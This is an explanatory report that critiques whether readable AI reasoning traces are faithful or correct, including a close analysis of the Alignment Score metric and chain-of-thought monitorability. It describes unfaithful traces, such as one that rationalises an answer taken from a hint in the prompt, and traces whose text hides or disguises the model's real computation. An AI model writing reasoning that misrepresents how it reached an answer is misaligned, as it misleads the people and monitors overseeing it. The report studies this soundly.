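# Whether readable and coherent AI reasoning can be trusted as faithful or correct reasoning

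## What reasoning traces are and what their readability might show

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes between a question and its final answer. Prompting models to write traces took hold in 2022, when models solved simple logic and math problems better if asked to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have trained models to write traces without being asked, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* People read traces to check answers, find bugs and watch for misbehavior, and they often use another program to do the reading. People tend to trust a clear, orderly trace, but whether they should depends on how the model produces the text and what they take it to show.

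According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces, and users may see a cleaned-up summary instead. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rightly distinguish such summaries from the raw traces, because a summary can be easy to read even when the original is not.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". S₀ is the user's question. Only the text passes from one round to the next. (Models do store some intermediate results to save time, but they could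 recompute all of them from the text.)

Levy and colleagues compare producing a reasoning trace to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed to continue, such as a partial sum or a private abbreviation. You would not write down every calculation you did in your head, and a stranger could easily misread the board.

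Writing a reasoning trace helps a model because it can do only a limited amount of computation each time it produces a token. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers, and that number limits how many operations can follow one another before the next token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing T steps raises this limit to T. In their idealized setting, a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a trace adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the question's length. These theorems concern what some transformer could compute,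 not what any trained model does with its trace, and they do not require the steps to make sense to a person.

So text can help produce an answer without explaining it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the first five numbers to get the last, but they don't explain how it got 42, because the program doesn't write down the multiplying and adding. A program that worked out two numbers per round and wrote only the second would show even less of its work. Another could add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 whenever it read one, so that its output ran 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would work equally well, but a reader who assumed these were the values it was calculating with would be wrong about all of them.

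A transformer also does many things at once within a round. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, it may recall the answer, recognize an entry in the multiplication table for 8 and carry out a division, all in parallel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a written sequence of steps can describe at most one of those routes.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. A model could in principle give the words private meanings, but they argue that models tend to use words in a trace much as people do because they learn from so much human writing. If they are right, a readable trace on a hard problem is some evidence about the model's computation, though other relevant reasoning may not appear in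 the trace.

### What training rewards

Much of the training that produces long traces is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. It is outcome-based when only the final answer earns the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a simple checker compared each final answer with the known one. A second reward depended only on whether the reasoning was between the right tags. The training algorithm then scored each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for the 16 attempts, and dividing by their standard deviation.

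Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right answer gets 1 point, and all 16 attempts are laid out correctly. The right attempts score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the text of the four right attempts more likely, including any nonsense in their traces, because the reward does not depend on the steps.

Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in leaving traces ungraded, because training then puts less pressure on them to look good, but it also puts no pressure on them to stay readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. When training its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. A released model's traces are therefore readable partly because developers trained for readability.

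### Five properties and four traces

"Good reasoning" can mean at least five things, and a small problem is enough to show how they differ. In the four invented traces below, the task is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, and each trace ends in the correct answer, 1/4.

- Common factor: "Both 16 and 64 divide by 16. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. So the fraction is 1/4."
- Cancelled sixes: "There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom. Cancel them. That leaves 1 on the top and 4 on the bottom, so the fraction is 1/4."
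- Number row: "64 48 32 16 null, vier!! 1:4 → 1/4"
- Answer key: the same words as the common-factor trace. This time, though, someone had left a note in the prompt giving the answer as 1/4, and the model would have finished with 1/5 if the note had said 1/5.

Readability is how easily a given reader, human or machine, can follow a trace. Someone who knows German, for example, will understand more of the number row, which subtracts 16 from 64 until nothing is left and counts four subtractions.

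Coherence is how well the steps appear, from the text, to fit together. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, defines it more narrowly. A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs, so "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing before it supplies the 42. The survey calls such judgments subjective because people disagree about which obvious steps a writer may leave out. The cancelled-sixes trace is coherent by either definition, since both sixes appear in the question.

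The trace that cancels the sixes fails on step validity, which asks whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. Digits are not factors, so cancelling them gives the right answer here only by luck. The same method wrongly reduces 13/34 to 1/4, and that trace would read just as well. Correctness concerns only the final answer, so a grader that checks final answers passes all four traces on 16/64. Outcome-based reinforcement learning would therefore reward the trace that cancels the sixes as much as the one that divides by a common factor.

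A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose that in the common-factor case the model did find and divide out the 16, and that in the number-row case it would have lost count without the row. Both traces are then faithful in what they include. The answer-key trace is unfaithful because the note determined the answer and the model added the arithmetic afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful case as one where the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and an unfaithful case as one where that influence can bypass the trace. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls these "CoT-as-computation" and "CoT-as-rationalisation", where CoT stands for chain of thought.

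| Trace | Readable | Coherent | Steps valid | Answer correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelled sixes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the model really did cancel digits |
| Number row | No | Hardly | Yes, once decoded | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes |
| Answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The common-factor and answer-key traces are word for word the same, so any score that depends only on the words must be the same for both. Readability therefore cannot establish whether a particular trace is faithful. It could still be useful if, for a given model and kind of question, readable traces were mostly faithful, but only experiments can show that.

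The same limit applies to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text. The judge receives the trace with instructions such as "rate from 1 to 5 how easy this reasoning is to follow" and returns a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which proposed the method under that name, reported that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. That figure measures agreement about which answer people prefer, not how accurately judges can tell whether a step is valid. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) also lists several known biases in judges, which can favor an answer because of its position on the page, its length or the fact that they wrote it. For such reasons, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats a judge's reliability as several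 properties to measure separately, including how accurate its verdicts are and how well it resists bias.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers worried about trusting convincing explanations before reasoning models existed. In 2020, these explanations were often heat maps, which color the input words that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, or short justifications from a separate text generator. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing plausible explanations, which convince people, with faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. They gave the example of a criminal court judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, its persuasiveness makes matters worse.

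Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human opinions of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. The same applies to people rating a reasoning trace. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that perfect faithfulness was probably unattainable, and asked for measures of how faithful a method is, so that one could call it faithful enough for a certain task or kind of input.

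Unlike a heat map, a reasoning trace comes before the answer and can help cause it, so it has a chance of being faithful that an explanation written afterwards lacks. Barez and colleagues therefore define faithfulness causally. The steps must be relevant, meaning that replacing one with its opposite should change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps, and the steps must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. Barez and colleagues add soundness, meaning correct standards of reasoning, but do not require it, because a model can itself reason badly. It seems cleaner to keep soundness separate, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) does by treating validity and faithfulness as separate targets. For example, if a model does arithmetic by wrongly cancelling digits and its trace says so, the trace is faithful even though the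 arithmetic is invalid.

### What a proxy has to do

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Readability is easy to score, while checking the validity of steps takes expertise and testing faithfulness takes experiments on the model, so it is tempting to use readability as a proxy for both. A valid proxy has to meet three requirements.

A useful proxy has to track its target case by case. Suppose one model's traces average 80 out of 100 for readability and 90% of its answers are right, while another model's traces average 50 for readability and 60% of its answers are right. Readability and correctness rise together across the two models, but within each model, the right and wrong answers might come with equally readable traces. In that case, readability wouldn't help a person judge whether a particular answer from either model is right. *PROXIMA*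 (2026), a framework for checking proxy measures in online experiments, addresses the same problem, since a proxy with a high overall correlation can point in the wrong direction for particular groups of users.

Readability also has to track its target for the right reason. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight words, and they would make better decisions for as long as the pattern lasted. But the maps would reveal nothing about how the model works, so they would be a useful signal of correctness and no evidence of faithfulness. Question difficulty could produce a similar pattern in traces if easy questions led to both tidy text and right answers.

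Finally, the proxy has to keep working once people or training rely on it. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes this problem for scores that rate explanations. Researchers validate a score on one set of systems, then developers build new systems to do well on it, and the original validation no longer covers the systems in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target. A proxy may still work when people or training rely on it, but it needs to be tested under those conditions.

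The checks on readability and coherence follow from these requirements. The report first covers how researchers calculate the two and introduces the Alignment Score, a 2025 measure of how closely the pattern of relations between a trace's steps matches that of a reference trace. It then covers the reported link between that score, accuracy and readability, and whether coherent reasoning is correct. Faithfulness needs separate experiments to test whether the written reasoning produced the answer and whether readers can tell which steps mattered. The number row is an example for the reverse question of whether unreadable reasoning can still be useful. The report then covers whether readable traces help people decide when to trust an answer, what they add when someone monitors a model for misbehavior, and what happens to them when training rewards readability.

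## How readability, coherence and the Alignment Score are calculated

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure readability or coherence. They ask people to rate a reasoning trace, ask an LLM judge to rate it, or calculate a score from its words. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier, found little standardization and sorted the criteria in use into four groups: groundedness (whether a step fits the question and the known facts), validity, coherence and utility (whether a step helps to reach the answer). Readability is not one of the four, so a rating of how easy a trace is to follow does not measure any of them.

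### Ratings from people and LLM judges

The most direct way to find out whether people can follow a trace is to ask them, either for an overall rating or for answers to narrower questions. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) used narrower questions. Each participant reviewed two French traces, already split into steps, with a tag for what each step did and a list of the earlier steps it depended on. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the tag was the best one available and whether the list included exactly the right steps. To answer the question about dependence, a reader has to work out how the argument fits together, so it probably tests coherence better than an overall rating does. It is also slow to answer, and a reader who cannot follow the subject cannot answer it.

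An LLM judge is cheaper and can apply one set of instructions to thousands of traces. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, the paper that presents the Alignment Score, print the rubric they gave their judges. The judge receives a multiple-choice question, its options and two traces in random order. It gives each trace a whole number from 1 to 10 on two scales:

- Readability: whether the trace is easy to understand, well structured and free of confusing repetition.
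- Logical completeness: whether it covers the key steps needed to justify the answer, with causal logic that is coherent and detailed enough.

The judge then picks the better trace on each scale, or declares a tie, and explains its choice in one to three sentences. The paper calls the logical completeness scores "coherence". This is broader than the usual meaning, since a trace whose steps fit together perfectly could still lose points for leaving out detail.

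Some details of the template could affect the scores. It does not include the correct answer, so the judge has to work out for itself whether a trace argues for the right option. The template has a field for the name of whatever produced each trace, but the paper does not say what was entered there. If the judge saw the new method's name beside a trace, it might favor that trace, even with the order shuffled. The paper's main text says that the judge sees a reference chain, but the printed template has no field for one.

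Wang and colleagues chose LLM judges to avoid human subjectivity and bias. In the paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), they state that they recruited no outside annotators and that the only human checking was their own review of the reference chains. Their readability scores therefore measure how easily certain language models follow a trace. The study did not test whether people agree with those models, though they may well.

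A strong judge might also rate a trace highly because it can easily fill in a missing step that would leave a smaller model stuck. This matters when a small model has to check a larger one, the situation Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) consider in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Roytburg and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had used "legibility" to mean quite different things. Some asked whether a person could follow the trace, one had an AI judge look for meaningless text, and another measured how well a weak checker could reject bad responses.

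### Measures calculated from the text

Automatic measures take little effort to run, give repeatable results, and use formulas anyone can inspect. They predate today's reasoning models. Golovneva and colleagues published ROSCOE, a suite of metrics for scoring step-by-step reasoning, in 2023.

Roytburg and colleagues use several measures of readability. They count tokens and steps because they consider a shorter trace easier to read. They measure redundancy by counting the steps that are too similar to any earlier step. They also count backtracking, where the model abandons one approach for another, though they need an LLM judge to identify it. But they point out that a trace reading only "the answer is 5" would score very well on all of these measures while showing no reasoning.

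Their own measure, transfer utility, depends on how well a weaker model can use the trace. They cut off a correct trace at many points, give each beginning to a small model, let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens and check its answer. First-order transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy over all the cutoffs. A trace would score about 50% if the small model failed whenever it saw less than half of the trace and succeeded whenever it saw more.

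The small model might copy an answer that appears early in the trace. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the text before the answer first appeared. The new rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.84 with the old ones, so copying does not explain most of the result.

How readable a model ranks depends heavily on the measure. Among the 12 models tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest first-order transfer utility but ranked tenth for brevity and eleventh for avoiding redundancy. GPT-OSS-120B had the least redundant traces but ranked eleventh on transfer utility. Either could reasonably be called the most readable, GPT-OSS-120B for a reader with little time and Kimi-K2-Thinking for a less capable reader.

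### The Alignment Score step by step

The Alignment Score is also automatic, but it compares a trace with an example instead of scoring it alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in November 2025 in a paper then titled *Chasing Consistency*, and later changed both the title and the formula. It needs two traces with the same number of separate steps: the one to be scored and a reference chain. In the version published in July 2026, the calculation goes like this:

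1. A natural language inference classifier, which is a language model trained to compare two statements, reads each pair of steps within a trace. It gives three probabilities: that one statement entails the other, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither (neutral).
2. The entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the classifier is: H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 if one label has all the probability and about 1.58 if all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.89, 0.11 and 0 give an entropy of 0.5, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 1.
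3. The entropies fill a square matrix with a row and a column for each step. The calculation keeps only the upper triangle, which has one entry for each pair. Three steps make three pairs, and five steps make ten.
4. Dividing each entry by the total turns the entries into shares that add up to 1. Call the shares p for the model's trace and q for the reference.
5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets of shares are. With m as the average of p and q, it is D = ½ KL(q‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m), where KL(a‖b) = Σ a log(a/b).
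6. The score is (1 − D) × 100.

The score compares where the classifier's uncertainty lies in the two traces. If most of it falls between the first and third steps in both, the score is high.

In an example with invented entropies, the reference chain explains in three steps why people see lightning before they hear thunder. The model's trace explains that freezing gives water an open structure, which makes ice less dense than liquid water, so ice floats.

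| Pair of steps | Reference entropy | Reference share | Model entropy | Model share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the reference, KL(q‖m) = 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.375) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.375) + 0.25 log₂(1), which is −0.146 + 0.208 + 0, or about 0.061. The model's divergence from m is the same because the model has the same shares in a different order. D is therefore about 0.061 bits, and the score is about 94.

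A large mismatch can still get a moderate score. If the reference entropies were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the model's were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be about 55, even though the main uncertainty would be in the wrong place. The paper doesn't state which logarithm it uses for D. With natural logarithms, the score in the table's example would be about 96, and the lowest possible score would be about 31 instead of 0.

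The change of formula matters more. The 2025 version used KL divergence directly, which would give the same trace a score of 75. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a score could fall below zero. Wang and colleagues rejected Jensen-Shannon divergence at the time, arguing that it smooths over subtle but critical mismatches. They later adopted it because it is bounded and more stable. Both arguments are reasonable, but scores from the two versions cannot be compared.

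### Thematic shift and redundant reasoning

Wang and colleagues also count two kinds of error, because a low Alignment Score does not show what is wrong with a trace. For both, a program turns each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It then compares two embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

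Thematic shift is the number of pairs of neighboring steps with a similarity below 0.563. Redundant reasoning is the number of steps whose similarity to at least one earlier step is above 0.816. Suppose neighboring steps in a four-step trace have similarities of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.90, and all other pairs are around 0.5. The trace has one thematic shift, between the second and third steps, and one redundant step, the fourth.

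These thresholds come from 256 sets of four-step traces written by Llama-2-13B-Chat, a model from 2023. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a shift at the 10th percentile of similarity between neighboring steps, and the threshold for redundancy at the 75th percentile of each step's highest similarity to an earlier one. So about a tenth of the neighboring pairs in those traces count as shifts and about a quarter of the later steps as redundant, whether or not a reader would object to them. A trace about ice may need to change topic to bring in density, and a long calculation may need to restate an earlier result. The counts are useful for comparing traces of the same kind, but they don't establish that any particular step is a mistake.

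### What the formula leaves out

Entropy depends on the three probabilities but not on which label each belongs to. If one step is "The jar holds eight coins" and the next is "The jar is not empty", the classifier might give entailment 0.89 and neutral 0.11. If the next step is instead "The jar is empty", it might give contradiction 0.89 and neutral 0.11. The entropy is 0.5 in both cases. Swapping the entailment and contradiction probabilities throughout a trace would leave its Alignment Score unchanged, as would replacing confident entailments with equally confident neutral labels. A trace of contradictions or unrelated remarks could therefore score 100 against a sound reference.

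As a partial safeguard, the 2025 version separately counted "logical disconnection", cases where the classifier labeled the last step as contradicting the conclusion. The published version dropped that count.

Multiplying every entropy by the same constant also leaves the score unchanged, because the shares stay the same. A model trace with entropies of 0.6, 1.2 and 0.6 scores 100 against a reference with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, although the classifier is twice as uncertain about every pair in the model trace.

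Comparing steps two at a time can also miss valid reasoning. For example, "Ice floats" follows from "Anything less dense than water floats" and "Ice is less dense than water" together, but from neither alone. A strict classifier would label all the pairs neutral, even though the argument is valid. The calculation also keeps only one entry per pair, although entailment has a direction. For example, "The jar holds eight coins" entails "The jar is not empty", but not the reverse.

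Wang and colleagues give a real example in which the weaker argument got the higher Alignment Score. The question is which animals would compete best for resources after a grassland fire. Two traces share their first three steps and both conclude that animals living underground would do best. The fourth step in the first trace is that those animals can reach resources the fire affected less, while in the second it is that animals nesting on the ground may lose their nests. The second trace scored higher, but the LLM judge chose the first on both logic and readability because the point about nests did not support the conclusion.

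None of this shows how often such mismatches occur. Models seldom write traces full of contradictions, and a measure with obvious gaps can still work well on ordinary text. Faithfulness is a different problem, because the formula uses no information from inside the model. Like any score based only on words, it cannot distinguish the common-factor trace from the answer-key one. Wang and colleagues call the score a diagnostic indicator and warn against treating a high score as a guarantee of truthfulness, accuracy or safety.

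### Two puzzles in the published method

A trace with one step and a conclusion has only one pair, so that pair's entropy equals the total and its share is 1. The reference's share is also 1, so D is 0 and the score must always be 100, with no spread. Yet Wang and colleagues report average one-step scores between 75.23 and 81.58 for eight models, with standard deviations of roughly 25 to 29.

They say one-step scores are lower in most cases because a single pair contains no information about how steps relate. I agree that a single pair is uninformative, but under their formula it should give a meaningless perfect score, not a low one.

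Perhaps the program that produced the results skipped the division into shares. Single entropies of 0.2 and 1.2 would then give a score of about 71, which is at least in the right range. The 2025 version printed an equation without the division next to an algorithm with it, so the two could easily have been confused. If the program did skip the division, multiplying all the entropies by a constant would change the score, but swapping entailment with contradiction still would not. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened, yet the finding that scores peak at two steps depends on it, because with the division one-step traces would always score highest. Running a one-step trace through the code would be a useful check before relying on the other numbers.

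The second puzzle concerns the reference chain. The prompt shows the model a worked example with its own question, options, answer and steps, then asks it to solve a new problem in the same style and with exactly the same number of steps. Each step must be one short sentence, without hedging. According to the paper's description, the worked example is the reference chain, and the calculation compares the new trace with it. This is why the example above could compare an explanation of floating ice with one about thunder. (The paper's algorithm gives each question its own reference, but does not say whether that reference answers the same question or is just the example paired with it.)

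If the reference answers a different question, it cannot show which steps the new question needs. A good explanation of thunder might have two independent facts leading to a conclusion, while a good explanation of floating ice might be a chain in which each step depends on the last. Scored against the thunder reference, the ice explanation would lose points for its chain structure, even though that structure suits the question. A trace scores high by copying the example's pattern, which Wang and colleagues partly intend. They write that the prompt leads the model to imitate the reference's reasoning style, and one of their captions describes higher scores as indicating stronger style imitation along with better logical coherence. To separate coherence from imitation, one could score each trace against a good reference for its own question that the model had never seen.

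## Checking the reported link between the Alignment Score, accuracy and readability

The Alignment Score could still predict accuracy or readability despite the gaps in its formula. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing models' average scores with their benchmark results. They also used the score to choose between several traces for the same question, and asked LLM judges to rate the chosen traces.

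### The questions, the models and the reference chains

The main experiments use 1,024 multiple-choice science questions and eight models from 2023 to 2025, including the small open model Falcon-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models wrote traces of one to four steps, and Wang and colleagues ran each setup five times because a model's answer to the same question can vary.

The reference chains came from stronger models. For each question and number of steps, a program picked GPT-5, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet at random to write a candidate chain, which produced more than 15,000 candidates. Wang and colleagues then narrowed them down:

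1. They discarded every candidate with a wrong answer.
2. An LLM judge rated the rest from 1 to 10 on readability and logical coherence, and only chains with an average above 8.50 stayed in. About 2,000 did.
3. The researchers looked through those in small batches for repetition, poor logic and filler such as "I will now think step by step".

They ended up with 256 reference chains for each number of steps, or 1,024 in all.

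The Alignment Score compares a trace with text that language models wrote, a language model rated highly and the researchers found acceptable. The appendix to the current version of the paper says that the final review was for quality assurance and did not collect human preference labels. Other descriptions of the reference chains can mislead readers about the role of human preferences. The first version, from November 2025, said that people had written the chains. The January 2026 abstract by Wang and colleagues calls the reference "human-preferred", and the paper's title refers to a comparison with human preferences.

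### Correlations across eight models

Wang and colleagues compared each model's average Alignment Score with its results on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). The correlations were 0.88 for MATH, 0.83 for GPQA and 0.87 for MMLU, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship.

These correlations are high, but each is calculated from eight models. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.88 and n = 8, z is 1.38 and the standard error is 0.45. The 95% confidence interval for z (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is 0.50 to 2.25, which corresponds to correlations from 0.46 to 0.98.

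| Benchmark | Correlation with average Alignment Score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| GPQA | 0.83 | 0.30 to 0.97 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.43 to 0.98 |

So the relationship is probably positive, but it could be anywhere from modest to almost perfect. These intervals are also a bit too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for example, come from the same developer and probably have a lot in common.

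The 2025 version of the paper shows how much a single model can change a correlation. Across seven models, it reported a correlation of 0.86 between the Alignment Score and scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The seven pairs of numbers in its table give 0.44, or 0.88 without GPT-Neo-2.7B. The current version uses other models and benchmarks, so its correlations aren't necessarily wrong, but it would be good to check them the same way.

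A larger problem is that almost anything that improves as models get better could plausibly show a correlation of this size. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, according to *One Capability or Many?* (2026). All three intervals in the table include 0.73. The three benchmarks probably also correlate with each other, so the three results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

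Release date alone does about as well. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between a model's release date and its measured capability across 757 models, yet a release date does not measure coherence. The paper acknowledges the limits of such correlations as evidence for its own capability scale: "Almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks."

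*Safetywashing* (2024) tests whether safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. It combines each model's scores on many capability benchmarks into one number, then calculates how strongly scores on the safety benchmark correlate with that number. If the correlation is high, the benchmark probably measures general capability and not a separate property. By this reasoning, the high correlations are slight evidence against the idea that the Alignment Score measures something specific to how well steps fit together. Eight models are too few to remove the effect of general capability and see what is left. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) had 18 models and five measures, and still declined to make any claim about an underlying common factor.

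Models with very different accuracy can also get similar Alignment Scores. In the 2025 version, LLaMA-13B scored 73.88 on two-step traces and GPT-4 scored 74.84. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, LLaMA-13B got 21% right and GPT-4 got 94.8%.

Someone reading a particular trace needs to know whether, for a given model, higher-scoring traces are more often right. Wang and colleagues do not report this, although they must have had the data, since every trace has both a score and an answer. One simple measure would be the chance that a randomly chosen right trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one from the same model. A result of 50% would mean the score is useless for this purpose, and 100% would mean it separates right from wrong perfectly.

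There is reason to expect a number much nearer 50% than the correlations suggest. In additional experiments with three newer models, the average scores for ordinary traces were 78.37, 78.57 and 78.57, with standard deviations of about 13 points. These probably describe the spread between individual traces, because averages over many questions would hardly vary that much between runs. The spread within each model is therefore many times the difference between models, and a correlation between model averages leaves it out.

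### Choosing traces by their score

The selection tests come closer to showing whether the score is useful for individual traces. Wang and colleagues use the usual method, majority voting, as their baseline. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is chosen. If five traces end in B, B, C, B and A, the answer is B, regardless of how readable the traces are.

Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives. ACSS chooses one trace from the group by a single criterion, which can be the fewest thematic shifts, the least redundant reasoning or the highest Alignment Score. SC-Align combines majority voting with the Alignment Score.

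Choosing traces by Alignment Score raised the average score by 7.99 points compared with majority voting, and accuracy by 0.57 points. The rise in the average score is not very informative, because always picking the trace with the highest score would raise the average even if the scores were random. The gain in accuracy matters, and it amounts to about six more correct answers in 1,024 questions.

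The results for the three newer models make even this small improvement seem less reliable. Each table cell gives accuracy as a percentage, followed by the Alignment Score in parentheses.

| Model | One ordinary trace | Majority voting | Highest Alignment Score | SC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 89.30 (78.37) | 90.86 (78.48) | 91.13 (84.23) | 90.38 (84.94) |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.67 (78.57) | 95.62 (79.00) | 96.41 (88.02) | 95.78 (87.74) |
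| GPT-5 | 94.47 (78.57) | 96.81 (78.84) | 95.84 (87.57) | 96.72 (88.00) |

Wang and colleagues say the table shows that improvements in the Alignment Score are "closely associated with gains in task accuracy". But compared with majority voting, accuracy rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three. For GPT-5, it fell with both methods while the score rose by about nine points. Averaged over all six cases, the score rose by 8.0 points and accuracy fell by 0.05. The standard deviations for accuracy are mostly between one and three points, which suggests that accuracy didn't noticeably change.

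The results are more favorable when the baseline is a single ordinary trace. Choosing the trace with the highest Alignment Score then improved accuracy for all three models, by 1.3 points on average. If the score had no connection with correctness, this should have helped no more than picking a trace at random. Majority voting also gained 1.3 points, so the Alignment Score did about as well, even though it does not use the answer. But the models sampled at a higher temperature (a setting that makes outputs more varied) when they wrote several traces, so the conditions differed in more than how the trace was chosen. With five runs per setup, the gain could also be mostly noise.

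Choosing traces with fewer thematic shifts or choosing those with less redundant reasoning lowered accuracy slightly compared with majority voting in the main experiments. Both methods also lowered accuracy for each of the three newer models, by about one point on average. This casts some doubt on whether these counts identify errors, since choosing traces with fewer errors should raise accuracy or at least not lower it.

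One possible explanation is that a good trace often has to change topic. The 2025 version, which used a somewhat different threshold, reported a rate of thematic shift in two-step traces of 59.47% for GPT-4 and 7.54% for GPT-Neo-2.7B, although GPT-4 was far more accurate on every benchmark. A capable model might introduce a new fact in each step, while a weak model repeats the wording of the question. A filter that selects traces for staying close to the question will therefore sometimes select a wrong answer over a correct one.

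Selecting on these two counts hardly changed the Alignment Score for the newer models either, moving it by less than one point in every case. The 2025 version reported that the same kind of selection improved the score by 29.84% on average for three-step traces, but it used the old formula and different models. Its test of whether selection improved performance reported only the Alignment Score, so readers could not tell whether selection gave more right answers.

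Comparing models shows most clearly that a high Alignment Score doesn't guarantee accuracy. After selection, traces from Falcon-7B had an average score of 80.15 but an accuracy of 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4o's ordinary traces had a lower average score, 78.81, and an accuracy of 93%. Selection inflated Falcon's score and not GPT-4o's, but someone who receives a trace often won't know whether it was the model's first attempt or the best-looking of several, which greatly affects how a score of 80 should be interpreted.

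### What the judges preferred

The evidence about readability comes from LLM judges that compared traces chosen by majority voting with traces chosen by SC-Align. Average coherence was 8.54 out of 10 with majority voting and 8.69 with SC-Align, and average readability was 8.23 and 8.45. Since both traces in a pair answer the same question, this is better evidence than a correlation across models, which could be entirely due to easier questions or stronger models.

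Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three judges and three versions of the classifier that supplies the probabilities for the Alignment Score. SC-Align had the higher average on both qualities in all nine combinations. The table shows each judge's results averaged over the three classifiers.

| Judge | Quality | Gain out of 10 | SC-Align preferred | Majority voting preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
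| GPT-4o | Coherence | 0.08 | 23.9% | 15.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | Readability | 0.22 | 36.0% | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Coherence | 0.16 | 51.5% | 37.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Readability | 0.23 | 50.5% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
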